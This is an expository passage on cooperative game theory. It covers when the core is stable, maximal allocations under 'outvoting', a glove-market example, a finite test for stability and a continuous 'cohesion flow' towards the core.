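Things are different when the core is not stable. Grabisch and Sudhölter work out the maximal allocations for three players who all have the same opportunities. The grand coalition is worth 1, each pair is worth a, and a single player is worth nothing:

v(1) = v(2) = v(3) = 0, v(12) = v(13) = v(23) = a, v(N) = 1.

Several earlier games belong to this family once all worths are divided by v(N). Dividing the dollar by majority vote is the case a = 1. The game with the single core allocation (1, 1, 1) is the case a = 2/3, and Shellshear's counterexample is the case a = 1/2. The core is nonempty when a is at most 2/3. No player gets more than 1 − a in a core allocation, because the other two must together get at least a.

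The game is convex if a is at most 1/2, because v(12) + v(13) = 2a ≤ 1 = v(N) + v(1). The core is therefore stable and equals the set of maximal allocations. When a is zero or negative, the core contains every imputation. When a is strictly between 0 and 1/2, the core is a hexagon whose corners are the permutations of (0, a, 1 − a). At a = 1/2, it is a triangle with corners (0, 1/2, 1/2), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2, 0).

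Once a exceeds 1/2, the core no longer touches the edges of the set of imputations. Its corners give two players 1 − a and the third 2a − 1, so every player gets at least 2a − 1, which is positive, in any core allocation. Since no player gets exactly their individual worth of 0, the core is not stable, and there must be maximal allocations outside it.

Suppose y outvotes x via players 1 and 2. The pair of players 1 and 3 includes an outsider, player 3, so it must get at least a in y, which leaves at most 1 − a for player 2. Similarly, the pair of players 2 and 3 must get at least a, which leaves at most 1 − a for player 1. Players 1 and 2 both get more in y than in x, so each had less than 1 − a in x.

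A single player cannot outvote any allocation. Every pair includes someone other than the objecting player, so outvoting would require each of the three pairs to receive at least a. Since the total is 1, no player could then receive more than 1 − a. With the other two players limited to 1 − a each, the objecting player would have to receive at least 2a − 1, which is more than the 0 that player can secure alone.

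Conversely, suppose x is outside the core and two players have less than 1 − a. Since x is outside the core, the third player has more than 1 − a, so the first two have less than a between them. They can raise their total to a while keeping each of their payoffs at or below 1 − a, because 2(1 − a) is at least a when a is at most 2/3. The third player is left with 1 − a, so the new allocation is in the core.

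So for 1/2 < a ≤ 2/3, an allocation outside the core is maximal exactly when at least two players have 1 − a or more. At a = 2/3, the core allocation (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) also meets this condition, so the maximal allocations are those at which at least two players have 1/3 or more.

When a = 0.6, no allocation outvotes (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), although two pairs have less than their worth. Players 1 and 3 have 0.55 between them, so they can strictly dominate it with (0.475, 0.4, 0.125), which gives them 0.6. But that would leave players 2 and 3 with 0.525, less than their worth. Any allocation that gives players 2 and 3 at least 0.6 leaves player 1 with at most 0.4, and player 1 already has 0.45. The same argument, with players 1 and 2 swapped, rules out outvoting through players 2 and 3.

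Letting one member of the objecting pair break even instead of gaining would not help, because player 1 or player 2 would have to accept a loss. Only player 3 could gain from a move to the core, and player 3 has no partner for that move.

### Stopping early

In this family, the maximal imputations outside the core are exactly those from which strict objections can never reach the core. The previous section showed this kind of trap for a = 2/3, and the argument extends to every a between 1/2 and 2/3.

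If players 1 and 2 both have at least 1 − a in an imputation outside the core, at least one of them has more. If both had exactly 1 − a, player 3 would have 2a − 1 and the allocation would be in the core. Players 1 and 2 together therefore have more than 2(1 − a), which is at least a, so any strict objection must come from player 3 and either player 1 or player 2.

If player 1 or player 2 joins player 3, the one who joins gains and so has more than 1 − a. The other is left with at least 1 − a, because the pair can take at most a. The new imputation is therefore of the same kind as the old one, so no sequence of strict objections reaches the core.

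At every other imputation outside the core, two players each have less than 1 − a, and they can move directly to a core allocation. So in this family, strict objections either reach the core in one step or cannot reach it.

For a from 1/2 to 2/3, the core is a triangle that covers (2 − 3a)² of the area of all imputations. In a trapped imputation, two players get 1 − a each, and the remaining 2a − 1 is divided among all three. For each pair of players, these imputations form a copy of the full triangle scaled by a factor of 2a − 1, so the three copies together cover 3(2a − 1)² of the area.

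| Worth of a pair | In the core | Maximal but outside the core | Not maximal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| 0.55 | 12.25% | 3% | 84.75% |
| 0.60 | 4% | 12% | 84% |
| 0.65 | 0.25% | 27% | 72.75% |
| 2/3 | a single point | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The two relations behave differently inside the trapped regions. From (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), pairs that take their whole excess and split it equally can go on forever:

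(0.45, 0.45, 0.1) → (0.475, 0.4, 0.125) → (0.4, 0.4375, 0.1625) → (0.41875, 0.4, 0.18125) → …

The allocations approach the core corner (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) but never reach it. Under outvoting, the process stops at the first allocation and player 3 keeps 0.1. Two weak objections would reach the corner exactly if player 3 took the whole gain from each, first with player 1 and then with player 2.

Outvoting can also lead into a trapped region from outside. At (0.3, 0.05, 0.65), players 1 and 2 could move to the core allocation (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), but they could also propose (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). This outvotes the current allocation because both players gain and the other two pairs each get at least 0.6. Players 1 and 2 then have 0.5 together and could get 0.6, but player 1 already has 0.4, the most that outvoting would allow, so they cannot both gain from another step. They are trapped only because they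 left part of their worth unclaimed. If an objecting pair takes its whole worth, outvoting in this family always leads straight to the core.

When the core is empty, the process can stop even sooner. In the dollar game a is 1, so a pair could outvote an imputation only if both of its members had less than 0. No imputation gives anyone less than 0, so every imputation is maximal. The majority cycle disappears because none of its votes counts as outvoting. Even the division (1, 0, 0) is maximal, although players 2 and 3 could take the whole dollar from player 1.

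A process of successive outvoting therefore cannot cycle, but it can stop early. If the core is stable, the process can stop only at a core allocation. Otherwise, it may stop at an allocation to which some coalition still has an objection in the ordinary sense.

### Why the maximal set is not a solution

Grabisch and Sudhölter devoted a section of their June 2020 draft to whether the set of maximal allocations, those that survive outvoting, should serve as a prediction or a recommendation for how to divide v(N). They rejected the proposal, and a later version of the paper moves the discussion to an appendix. The set does have some of the properties that game theorists look for. It does not depend on the players' names, it adjusts in the expected way when the units of payoff change, and it is never empty if the core is nonempty.

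One of their reasons is that the set may not be convex, so an average of two maximal allocations may not be maximal. With a = 0.6, both (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) and (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) are maximal. Their average is (0.45, 0.275, 0.275), where players 2 and 3 both have less than 0.4. They can outvote it with the core allocation (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Tossing a coin between two acceptable allocations gives each player the average payoff in expectation, yet the maximal set can exclude the allocation that pays those averages for certain.

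The set can also be unbounded. With a = 0.6, the allocations (2, 2, −3) and (200, 200, −399) are both maximal because each gives two players at least 0.4. Player 3 would do better to leave and get 0, and under ordinary domination could object alone. But a single player cannot outvote anything in this game, because the condition meant to protect outsiders requires the player's proposal to satisfy all three pairs. Any such proposal must give player 3 at least 0.2, which player 3 cannot secure without a partner.

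One could remove these allocations by considering only imputations. Grabisch and Sudhölter also note that such allocations cannot occur in games where each player gets exactly their individual worth in some core allocation. But in the family above, they can occur for every a between 1/2 and 2/3.

The unbounded part also appears suddenly. For any a slightly above 1/2, the allocation (2 − a, 2 − a, 2a − 3) is maximal. As a falls toward 1/2, this allocation approaches (1.5, 1.5, −2), which is not maximal when a is exactly 1/2, because player 3 alone can outvote it with (0.5, 0.5, 0), which gives every pair at least 0.5. An arbitrarily small change in the worth of a pair can therefore determine whether an allocation that gives player 3 about −2 is maximal.

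Finally, a maximal allocation can give a positive share to a player who contributes nothing. If the game with a = 2/3 gains a null player 4, who adds nothing to the worth of any coalition, the only core allocation is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). Grabisch and Sudhölter show that (2/5, 2/5, 0, 1/5) is also maximal, so player 4 can get a fifth of the total while player 3, who is as productive as players 1 and 2, gets nothing.

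Under ordinary domination, players 1, 2 and 3 could share player 4's fifth and all gain, but they cannot outvote the allocation. Players 3 and 4 are worth nothing without the others, so any objection must include player 1 or player 2. If player 1 joins and gains, player 1 has more than 2/5, which leaves less than 3/5 for the other three players. Those three are worth 2/3 together, and they cannot all belong to the objecting coalition, because that coalition would then be N. Outvoting therefore requires them to get their worth, which rules out the objection. If player 2 joins instead, the same argument applies to players 1, 3 and 4.

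The maximal set never gives a null player less than zero, but it can give such a player more than zero, as in this example. Player 4 keeps 1/5 because players 1 and 2 already have more than their core payoffs of 1/3, and neither can gain more under outvoting.

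## A five-player game whose core is not stable

In the three-player games with pairs of equal worth, the allocations outside the core that nothing outvotes are also the ones from which strict objections cannot reach the core. With five players, these two sets of allocations can differ. Grabisch and Sudhölter test their theory of stable cores on a game built from two lists, (2, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1). A coalition's worth is the smaller of its members' totals in the two lists.

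The game describes a market for two goods that are useful only together, such as left and right gloves. Player 1 owns two left gloves, player 2 owns one, and players 3, 4 and 5 own one right glove each. A pair sells for 1, and a single glove is worthless. Players 2 and 3 can therefore earn 1 together, players 1, 3 and 4 can earn 2, and all five players can earn 3.

In a core allocation, players 1, 4 and 5 must get at least 2, and players 2 and 3 at least 1. These two coalitions split the five players between them, so they get exactly 2 and 1. The same holds if player 3 changes places with player 4 or 5, so player 2 gets exactly 1 together with any of the three, and all three get the same amount t. The core allocations are

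(2 − 2t, 1 − t, t, t, t), with t between 0 and 1.

Here t is the price of a right glove and 1 − t is the price of a left one. The core is the line segment between the two lists.

Only eleven coalitions need to count as relevant: the five single players, the three pairs of player 2 with a right-glove owner, and the three trios of player 1 with two right-glove owners.

### Two prices for the same glove

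At (1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5), player 1 in effect buys gloves from players 4 and 5 for 0.5 each, while player 2 gets player 3's glove for nothing. The trios {1, 3, 4} and {1, 3, 5} each get a total of 1.5 but could get 2 on their own. Every other coalition gets at least its worth, so only these two could outvote the allocation.

Suppose {1, 3, 4} outvotes (1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5) with an allocation y. The coalitions {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4} each include a player outside {1, 3, 4}, so y must give them at least 2 and 1, respectively. Together they contain every player once, and the total is 3, so they get exactly 2 and 1. By the same reasoning, {1, 4, 5} and {2, 3} get exactly 2 and 1. Since {2, 3} and {2, 4} both get 1, players 3 and 4 get the same amount t. Players 2 and 5 must also get at least 1 together, so player 5 gets at least t. Players 1, 3 and 5 share exactly 2, so player 1 gets at most 2 − 2t.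 Player 4 gains only if t is above 0.5, and player 1 gains only if t is below 0.5, so they cannot both gain. A similar argument rules out {1, 3, 5}, so nothing outvotes (1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5), and the core is not stable.

Player 1 would like to buy from player 3, who is getting nothing, but player 1 needs two right gloves and only player 3's is cheap. The other must come from player 4 or 5, neither of whom will join for 0.5 or less, and outvoting requires both suppliers to get the same price.

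The allocation (1, 1, 0, 0.1, 0.9) looks similar, since player 1 still pays 1 for two gloves. Now, however, player 4 gets only 0.1, so player 1 can drop player 5 and buy from players 3 and 4 at any common price between 0.1 and 0.5. A price of 0.4 gives the core allocation (1.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), which outvotes the original via {1, 3, 4}. (Grabisch and Sudhölter print the coalition as {1, 2, 4}, which must be a slip, because player 2 drops from 1 to 0.6.)

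In general, {1, 3, 4} can outvote an imputation x exactly when

x₁/2 + x₃ < 1 and x₁/2 + x₄ < 1.

Player 1 earns half of its payoff from each left glove, so each of the two pairs of gloves must currently bring its owners less than 1. For the trio to be short, the two pairs need only bring their owners less than 1 on average.

With this rule one can find every maximal allocation outside the core. They are the allocations

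(2 − 2s, 1 − r, r, s, s), with 0 ≤ r < s ≤ 1,

and those that result from exchanging players 3, 4 and 5. Player 1 pays both suppliers the same price s, and player 2 pays the third supplier a lower price r. The reverse arrangement does not last. If player 2 paid the higher price, player 2 could switch to one of player 1's suppliers at a price in between, and a player with one left glove needs only one such switch.

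These exceptions have zero volume in the set of imputations, because an imputation of this game has four payoffs that can vary freely, while a two-price allocation has only r and s. In the three-player family, by contrast, the exceptions cover up to a third of the imputations.

Nor do they trap ordinary strict objections. Players 1, 3 and 4 can object first, followed by players 1, 3 and 5:

(1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5) → (1.1, 1, 0.3, 0.6, 0) → (1.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4).

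The first step does not count as outvoting because it leaves players 1, 3 and 5 with only 1.4. It also leaves player 5 with nothing, which creates the second cheap supplier that player 1 lacked. A similar pair of steps works from every two-price allocation. The core of this game is not stable, but two strict objections are enough to reach it from any imputation.

### If some members may break even

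Weak objections can reach the core in one step. From (1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5), players 1, 3 and 4 can move to the core allocation (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where player 3 gains 0.5 and the other two keep the same payoffs. From any two-price allocation, the same three players can likewise raise player 3's price to s without changing what players 1 and 4 get.

This core is stable under weak domination. The only obstacle was that no price could make players 1 and 4 both strictly better off, although one price left both exactly as well off as before. Switching to weak domination does not solve the problem in the three-player family. Grabisch and Sudhölter conclude that their test for a stable core, which uses strict domination throughout, cannot simply be adapted to weak domination.

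### A finite test

The argument for the glove market relied on that game's symmetry. Checking directly whether an arbitrary game's nonempty core is stable means taking each of the infinitely many allocations outside the core and searching infinitely many core allocations for one that dominates it. The core is stable exactly when every allocation outside it is outvoted by some allocation, so Grabisch and Sudhölter look instead for an allocation outside the core that nothing outvotes.

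The first step is to sort the allocations into regions according to which of the eleven relevant coalitions are short. There are 2,047 nonempty sets of these coalitions, but many correspond to no allocation. For example, {1, 4, 5} and {2, 3} cannot both be short, because the total would then be less than 3. More generally, the short coalitions cannot include a balanced collection. Regions in which a pair or a single player is short can also be skipped, because every allocation in them is outvoted by some core allocation. If players 2 and 3 have less than 1 between them, for instance, some price makes both better off.

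That leaves seven regions, in each of which at least one of the three trios is short. Because the right-glove owners are interchangeable, these regions fall into three kinds, with one, two or three short trios.

| Short trios | An allocation in the region | A core allocation that outvotes it |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 3, 4} | (0, 1, 0, 0, 2) | (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| {1, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5} | (1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | none |
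| all three | (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) |

A single example does not show what happens throughout a region, since the middle region also contains (1, 1, 0, 0.1, 0.9), which a core allocation does outvote. The test requires a way to decide whether a core allocation outvotes a given allocation, and then a way to decide this for a whole region.

The conditions for y to outvote x via S are all lower bounds on what players or coalitions get in y. The limit on what S can take is also a lower bound, because it means that the outsiders together must get at least v(N) − v(S). We can use balancing weights to check whether v(N) is enough to meet all these bounds at once, as the Bondareva–Shapley theorem does for the core.

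For S = {1, 3, 4}, one such set of weights is 1 on player 4 and one half each on player 1, {1, 3, 5}, {2, 3} and {2, 5}. The bounds then add up to

x₄ + x₁/2 + 2/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = x₁/2 + x₄ + 2.

This quantity must be less than 3, which gives the earlier condition x₁/2 + x₄ < 1. At (1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5) the quantity equals 3, so the trio cannot outvote that allocation. Because there are finitely many minimal balanced collections, each short coalition has a finite list of such inequalities, all of which must hold for it to outvote x.

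An allocation is therefore maximal if every short coalition has at least one inequality that fails. Each failure gives a lower bound, this time on x, such as x₁/2 + x₄ ≥ 1. The region adds more lower bounds on x, because coalitions that are not short get at least their worth, and the players outside a short coalition S get more than v(N) − v(S). The test is to choose one failed inequality for each short coalition and check again whether all the bounds can be met within v(N). This is checked by balancing weights as before, except that some bounds now count a player only in part, as x₁/2 does. Grabisch and Sudhölter call the combination nested balancedness. The core is stable if, in every region and for every choice of failed inequalities, the bounds cannot all be met within v(N).

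Take the region where all three trios are short. If {1, 3, 4} cannot outvote x, then x₁/2 + x₃ or x₁/2 + x₄ is at least 1, and corresponding statements hold for the other trios. One large sum can block only the two trios that contain its right-glove owner, so at least two of the three sums must reach 1. Suppose they are the sums for players 3 and 4. Since {1, 3, 4} is short, players 2 and 5 have more than 1, and the bounds are

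x₁/2 + x₃ ≥ 1, x₁/2 + x₄ ≥ 1 and x₂ + x₅ > 1.

Adding them up counts each player exactly once and gives a total above 3, which is impossible. Nothing in this region is maximal.

If only {1, 3, 4} and {1, 3, 5} are short, we can choose x₁/2 + x₄ ≥ 1 and x₁/2 + x₅ ≥ 1 as the failed inequalities. Players 2 and 3 together have at least 1, but they need not have more, because {1, 4, 5} is not short. The three bounds add up to exactly 3, the total payoff, so they can all hold at once, as they do at (1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5).

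### Quicker ways to prove stability

Many games can be shown to have a stable core without the full test. Convexity is sufficient, and so is a weaker condition that Sharkey found in 1982, that the core is large. *The Shapley Value of Exact Assignment Games* (Hoffmann and Sudhölter, 2005) describes this condition. A core is large if, for every list of payoffs that gives each coalition at least its worth, some core allocation gives no player more than the list does. The list may add up to more than v(N). In the glove market, (1, 1, 0, 1, 1) gives every coalition at least its worth, but the only core allocation that gives player 3 nothing gives player 1 two, so the core is not large. The paper also gives a five-player game in which a coalition's worth is the smallest total its members receive under any of three lists, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1). The core of that game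 is large and therefore stable.

Kikuta and Shapley weakened the requirement further in 1986. They called a coalition extendable if every division of its worth that leaves no smaller group within it short can be completed to a core allocation by choosing payoffs for the outsiders. If every coalition is extendable, the core is stable. This is because any allocation outside the core has a short coalition that contains no smaller short one. If its members split their excess equally, their new payoffs can be extended to a core allocation that dominates the original. In the glove market the pair {2, 3} is extendable, because any division of 1 between them corresponds to a price. The trio {1, 3, 4} is not, because it could divide its worth as 1.5, 0 and 0.5, whereas core allocations always pay players 3 and 4 the same.

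Shellshear and Sudhölter (2009) showed in *On core stability, vital coalitions, and extendability* that it is enough to check coalitions that are both vital and exact. A coalition is vital if it can divide its worth so that every smaller group inside it gets more than that group's own worth, and exact if some core allocation gives it exactly its worth. For several classes of games, including matching games, the condition is also necessary, but some other games have stable cores without meeting it. Grabisch and Sudhölter found that all vital coalitions are extendable exactly when the core dominates every list of payoffs that gives some coalition less than its worth, even lists that add up to more than v(N).

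### Quicker ways to rule it out

Gillies's condition requires that each player get exactly their individual worth in some core allocation. It is easy to check, but it can fail without any change in the core. In Shellshear's counterexample, where each pair is worth 1 and all three players together are worth 2, suppose player 1 alone is worth −1 instead of 0. The core stays the same, but (−1, 1.5, 1.5) is now an imputation. No core allocation dominates it, because none gives player 2 or 3 more than 1, and player 1 alone can secure only −1, which is less than any core allocation gives them.

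Another warning sign is an allocation at which exactly two relevant coalitions, S and T, are short and together include everyone. Suppose a core allocation dominated it via one of them, say S. The players outside S, who all belong to T, would together lose as much as S gained. The members of T who are also in S would gain less than that amount, so T as a whole would lose and still be short, but no coalition is short at a core allocation.

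Laplace Mermoud and colleagues apply this to a four-player game in which any three players are worth 0.6, all four are worth 1 and smaller coalitions are worth nothing. At (0.05, 0.45, 0.05, 0.45), only {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4} receive less than they are worth, so the core is not stable.

The glove market passes both checks. Its two short trios leave out player 2, and each player gets zero at one end of the core. The game is even exact, meaning that every coalition gets exactly its worth in some core allocation. Biswas and three co-authors proved in 1999 that exact games with up to four players have stable cores, so an exact game with an unstable core needs at least five players. Grabisch and Sudhölter add that if a core is stable in at least one game that has it, it is also stable in the exact game that has it. The glove market's core is therefore unstable in every game that has it.

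### Who owns the gloves

In an assignment game, each buyer can trade with at most one seller and each seller with at most one buyer, and a table shows what each pair would make. Solymosi and Raghavan proved in 2001 that when the table is square and arranged so that the best matching runs down its diagonal, the core is stable if and only if each diagonal entry is the largest in its row and its column. They called this property a dominant diagonal.

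If two people each owned one of player 1's left gloves, the glove market would be an assignment game with three owners on each side. Every entry in the table would be 1, so the diagonal would be dominant and the core stable. An owner who paid too much could then switch to a cheaper supplier without having to find a second one.

Atay, Núñez and Solymosi (2024), in *A many-to-one job market*, study firms that can hire several workers. The glove market has this form, with player 1 as a firm with two jobs, player 2 as a firm with one, and three workers who each produce 1 at either firm. The dominant diagonal now requires that, in a best matching, each firm employs the workers who are worth most to it and each worker is at the firm where they are worth most. Atay and colleagues show that this is still necessary for a stable core but no longer sufficient. The glove market meets the condition, since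 every worker is worth 1 everywhere. Their own counterexample has unequal values:

| | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 (two jobs) | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Firm 2 (one job) | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Firm 1 employs A and B, and firm 2 employs C. Suppose A gets 6, B gets 4, firm 2 gets 5, and firm 1 and C get nothing. Firm 1 and C could make 1 together, and no other coalition could use a core allocation to object, because A and B already have the most they can get in the core. Firm 1 can get something in the core only if A or B takes a pay cut. If firm 1 and C share no more than the 1 they can make, a cut for A leaves firm 1, A and C with less than the 7 they could produce together, and a cut for B leaves firm 1, B and C with less than the 5 they could produce. So no core allocation can give both firm 1 and C a gain out of that 1.

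A job market of this kind is convex exactly when no firm has more useful workers than jobs and no worker is useful to more than one firm. Convexity guarantees a stable core. Atay and colleagues leave open whether the core is stable in markets that fall between this strict condition and the dominant diagonal.

### The cost of the test and what remains open

Laplace Mermoud and colleagues turned the full test into a computer program. It starts from the list of minimal balanced collections, which depends only on the number of players. There are 42 for four players, 1,292 for five, 200,214 for six and 132,422,036 for seven, and the seven-player list took 63 hours to produce. The program took 1.5 seconds to find that the glove market's core is not stable, and about 18 minutes for a six-player game.

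Raising v(N) in the glove market from 3 to 3.1, with the other worths unchanged, makes the test much harder. The number of relevant coalitions rises from 11 to 14, and the number of regions to check rises from 7 to 51. In one of these regions six coalitions are short, and Laplace Mermoud and colleagues estimate that this region alone would take more than 200 hours. The program has to try every combination of one balanced collection per short coalition, so each additional short coalition multiplies the number of combinations.

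One can settle this game by hand, using an allocation from a different region. At (1, 1, 0, 0.55, 0.55), only {1, 3, 4} and {1, 3, 5} get less than their worth. Suppose a core allocation dominates it via {1, 3, 4}, which must then get exactly 2. Players 2 and 3 together need at least 1, and players 2 and 4 together can have at most 1.1, because the other three need 2. Player 4 therefore gets at most 0.1 more than player 3. If player 4 gets more than 0.55, player 3 gets more than 0.45, which leaves less than 1 for player 1, who must get more than 1 to be better off. The same argument rules out {1, 3, 5}, so no core allocation dominates this one, and the core is not stable.

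The calculation works whenever 3 ≤ v(N) < 4. When v(N) is 4 or more, the core is stable. Players 2 and 5 can then get at least 1 each while {1, 3, 4} divides its 2 in any way that satisfies its smaller groups. This makes {1, 3, 4} extendable, and the other coalitions that matter also become extendable.

In any game, the core becomes stable once v(N) is high enough. Grabisch and Sudhölter do not know whether raising v(N) can ever make a stable core unstable, though it does not in this game. They also leave open whether a game must have a stable core if it is the limit of games with stable cores.

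The bounds for a region can fail to fit because they add up to more than v(N), or because they add up to exactly v(N) and one of them is strict, as when all three trios are short. Grabisch and Sudhölter looked for a game in which the test has to rely on a total above v(N) without any strict bound. They did not find one, and whether such a game exists is also an open question.

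## Continuous adjustment towards the core

In most of the processes so far, only one coalition moves at a time. Laplace Mermoud studied a process in which all coalitions that get less than their worth pull on the allocation at once, each with a force proportional to its excess. The allocation then moves continuously instead of jumping, and if the game has a core, it always moves towards the core.

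The worked example has three players and

v(S) = −(3/2)|S||N∖S|,

where |S| is the number of players in S and |N∖S| the number outside it. Each single player and each pair is therefore worth −3, and the grand coalition is worth 0. The worths are negative only because Laplace Mermoud shifts all payoffs so that v(N) = 0. Adding 3 to every player's payoff gives a game in which single players are worth 0, pairs 3 and the grand coalition 9. In the shifted payoffs, the core contains the allocations that give every player between −3 and 3.

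Suppose the players start at (−4, −3, 7). Player 1 could get −3 alone and is short by 1. Players 1 and 2 have −7 together and could get −3, so they are short by 4. No other coalition is short. The total dissatisfaction D is half the sum of the squared excesses of the short coalitions:

D = ½(1² + 4²) = 8.5.

D is zero at core allocations and positive everywhere else.

A coalition of s players with excess e raises each member's payoff at the rate e(1 − s/n) and lowers each outsider's at the rate e·s/n, which leaves the total unchanged. Here player 1 pulls in the direction (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and the pair {1, 2} pulls in the direction (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) with four times the force. The sum is (2, 1, −3). Player 3 loses from both pulls, while player 2 loses a little from player 1's pull but gains more from the pair's.

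Laplace Mermoud calls the resulting motion the cohesion flow. Its direction changes as the excesses change, and in this example one can solve the equations exactly.

| Time | Allocation | Excess of {1} | Excess of {1, 2} | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−4, −3, 7) | 1 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 0.77 | (−3, −2.32, 5.32) | 0 | 2.32 | 2.7 |
| 2 | (−2.35, −1.67, 4.02) | none | 1.02 | 0.52 |
| 5 | (−1.91, −1.23, 3.14) | none | 0.14 | 0.01 |
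| limit | (−1.84, −1.16, 3) | none | 0 | 0 |

At time 0.77, player 1 has −3 and stops pulling alone. After that, only the pair pulls, and its excess halves about once per unit of time.

An ordinary objection would have reached the core faster, in a single step. If players 1 and 2 take their whole excess and split it equally, they arrive at (−2, −1, 3), the core allocation nearest to the starting point. The flow ends slightly to one side of that allocation because of player 1's separate claim.

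### Why the flow cannot cycle

D falls fastest in the combined direction. It falls at a rate equal to the sum of the squares of the players' rates of change, which at the start is 2² + 1² + 3² = 14. A cycle would return D to its starting value, so no cycle can occur as long as D keeps falling.

D would stop falling only if the pulls cancelled out. To see that they cannot do so outside a nonempty core, take any core allocation c and consider the distance from the current allocation x to c. Half the square of this distance changes at the rate

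Σ e_S [x(S) − c(S)],

where the sum runs over the short coalitions and e_S is the excess of S. Since c gives S at least v(S), the bracket is at most −e_S, and the whole sum is at most −2D. Outside the core this is negative, so the allocation must be moving, and it must be getting closer to c. Because c could be any core allocation, the flow approaches all of them at once.

Grotte (1974), in *The Dynamics of Cooperative Games*, used this argument for a family of flows that includes Laplace Mermoud's. The argument also shows that the path settles at a single core allocation. If the path kept returning to the neighbourhoods of two different core allocations, its distance from each would rise every time it left.

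Laplace Mermoud proves that in every balanced game the core is the "unique minimal global attractor" of the flow. The flow carries every allocation towards the core, including those that give some players less than they can get alone. Allocations that start near the core stay near it. No smaller set attracts every allocation, because core allocations do not move.

Paths that start outside the core approach it without ever reaching it. The direction of the flow varies smoothly enough for a standard theorem on differential equations to apply, and by that theorem exactly one path passes through each allocation, so two different paths cannot meet. Each core allocation is itself a stationary path, so a path from outside cannot reach it in finite time. Laplace Mermoud's statement that the game "eventually reaches the core" is therefore true only in the limit.

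### Objections can make things worse

Moving to a dominating allocation can raise total dissatisfaction, D. In the network game, where v(12) = v(13) = 8, v(23) = 4 and v(N) = 12, the allocation (2, 5, 5) leaves pairs 12 and 13 short by 1 each, so D is 1. If players 1 and 2 object with (2.5, 5.5, 4), they receive their full value of 8, but players 1 and 3 are now short by 1.5, and D rises to 1.125.

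In the four-player game where objections cycle despite a stable core, D is the same at all three allocations of the cycle because each objection only moves the same two shortfalls to different pairs. At (0.7, 0.3, 0, 1), for example, players 2 and 3 together are short by 0.7 and players 1 and 3 by 0.3, which gives D = 0.29.

The cohesion flow leaves that cycle immediately. At (0.7, 0.3, 0, 1) the two pulls add up to (−0.2, 0.2, 0.5, −0.5), so the allocation moves in a straight line towards equal shares, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Player 4, who kept a whole dollar throughout the cycle, now loses money because each pull takes the same amount from every outsider.

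Laplace Mermoud showed that outvoting never raises D. In fact, it must lower D, because it reduces the objecting coalition's shortfall without creating or increasing a shortfall for any other coalition. This gives a second proof that outvoting cannot cycle, separate from the one based on transitivity.

### When every objection hurts another short coalition

At (2, 5, 5), players 1 and 2 can object only if player 2 gains, and because the total is fixed, players 1 and 3 together lose whatever player 2 gains. Likewise, any objection by players 1 and 3 reduces the combined payoff of players 1 and 2. Both pairs are already short, so the rise in D does not come from a badly chosen proposal.

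Laplace Mermoud calls a region of this kind a blind spot. Outside blind spots, some change makes every member of one short coalition better off without reducing the total of any other short coalition, but inside them no such change exists. Whether one exists depends only on which coalitions are short, not on how short they are, because the effect of a transfer of money on each coalition's total doesn't depend on the starting point.

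A game with a stable core has no blind spots. A core allocation that dominates x makes every member of some short coalition better off and gives every other short coalition at least its worth. No core allocation can do this if x is in a blind spot.

When the core is nonempty, some transfer always raises the totals of all the short coalitions at once. At (2, 5, 5), a transfer from players 2 and 3 to player 1 does this. But only player 1 gains from it, and player 1 cannot object alone.

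The conflict arises because player 2 alone and the pair {1, 3} form a partition, so their payoffs always add up to v(N), and one can gain only if the other loses. More generally, the weighted payoffs in any balanced collection add up to v(N). Suppose a balanced collection consists of short coalitions and at least one single member of a short coalition S. A gain for that member then means a loss for one of the short coalitions in the collection, so S cannot object without hurting another short coalition. Conversely, by linear duality, if no such collection exists, S has an objection that hurts no other short coalition. An allocation is in a blind spot when no short coalition can object without hurting another.

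The core can be unstable even when there are no blind spots. At (1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5) in the five-player glove market, the two short trios are {1, 3, 4} and {1, 3, 5}. Players 1, 3 and 4 could each take 0.1 from player 2, which would raise both trios' totals. But players 2 and 3, who together had exactly their worth of 1, would be left with 0.8. The definition of a blind spot leaves out coalitions that are satisfied at the start, and in the glove market those are the ones that prevent a move into the core.

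The cohesion flow does not get stuck at blind spots. At (2, 5, 5) it moves in the direction (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), straight towards (4, 4, 4). The totals of the pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} rise, although players 2 and 3 each lose.

The flow does not always reduce every coalition's shortfall, however. At (2, 4.5, 5.5), players 1 and 2 are short by 1.5 and players 1 and 3 by only 0.5. The adjustment for the larger shortfall outweighs the adjustment for the smaller one, so the total of players 1 and 3 falls at first. The flow is guaranteed only to reduce the sum of the squared excesses.

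### Transfers by one coalition at a time

Economists and mathematicians had looked for step-by-step routes to a solution long before. Stearns (1968), in *Convergent transfer schemes for N-person games*, used payments between individual players that lead to the kernel, a different set from the core. Player i's claim on player j is the largest excess of any coalition that contains i but not j, and j's claim on i is defined the same way with the players swapped. The kernel consists roughly of the allocations at which the two claims are equal for every pair of players.

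These claims do not disappear when every coalition is satisfied. In the network game the kernel is the single allocation (6⅔, 2⅔, 2⅔), well inside the core. From (2, 5, 5), Stearns's payments lead to the kernel, while the cohesion flow goes only as far as (4, 4, 4), on the edge of the core.

In 1974, Wang found a procedure that leads to the core. According to Grotte, it adapts Agmon's relaxation method, which solves systems of linear inequalities by repeatedly correcting a violated one. Every second step distributes a total other than v(N), and the next step corrects it. Grotte describes a variant that keeps the total fixed. Wu's *A Dynamic Theory for the Class of Games with Nonempty Cores* (1977) belongs to the same line of work.

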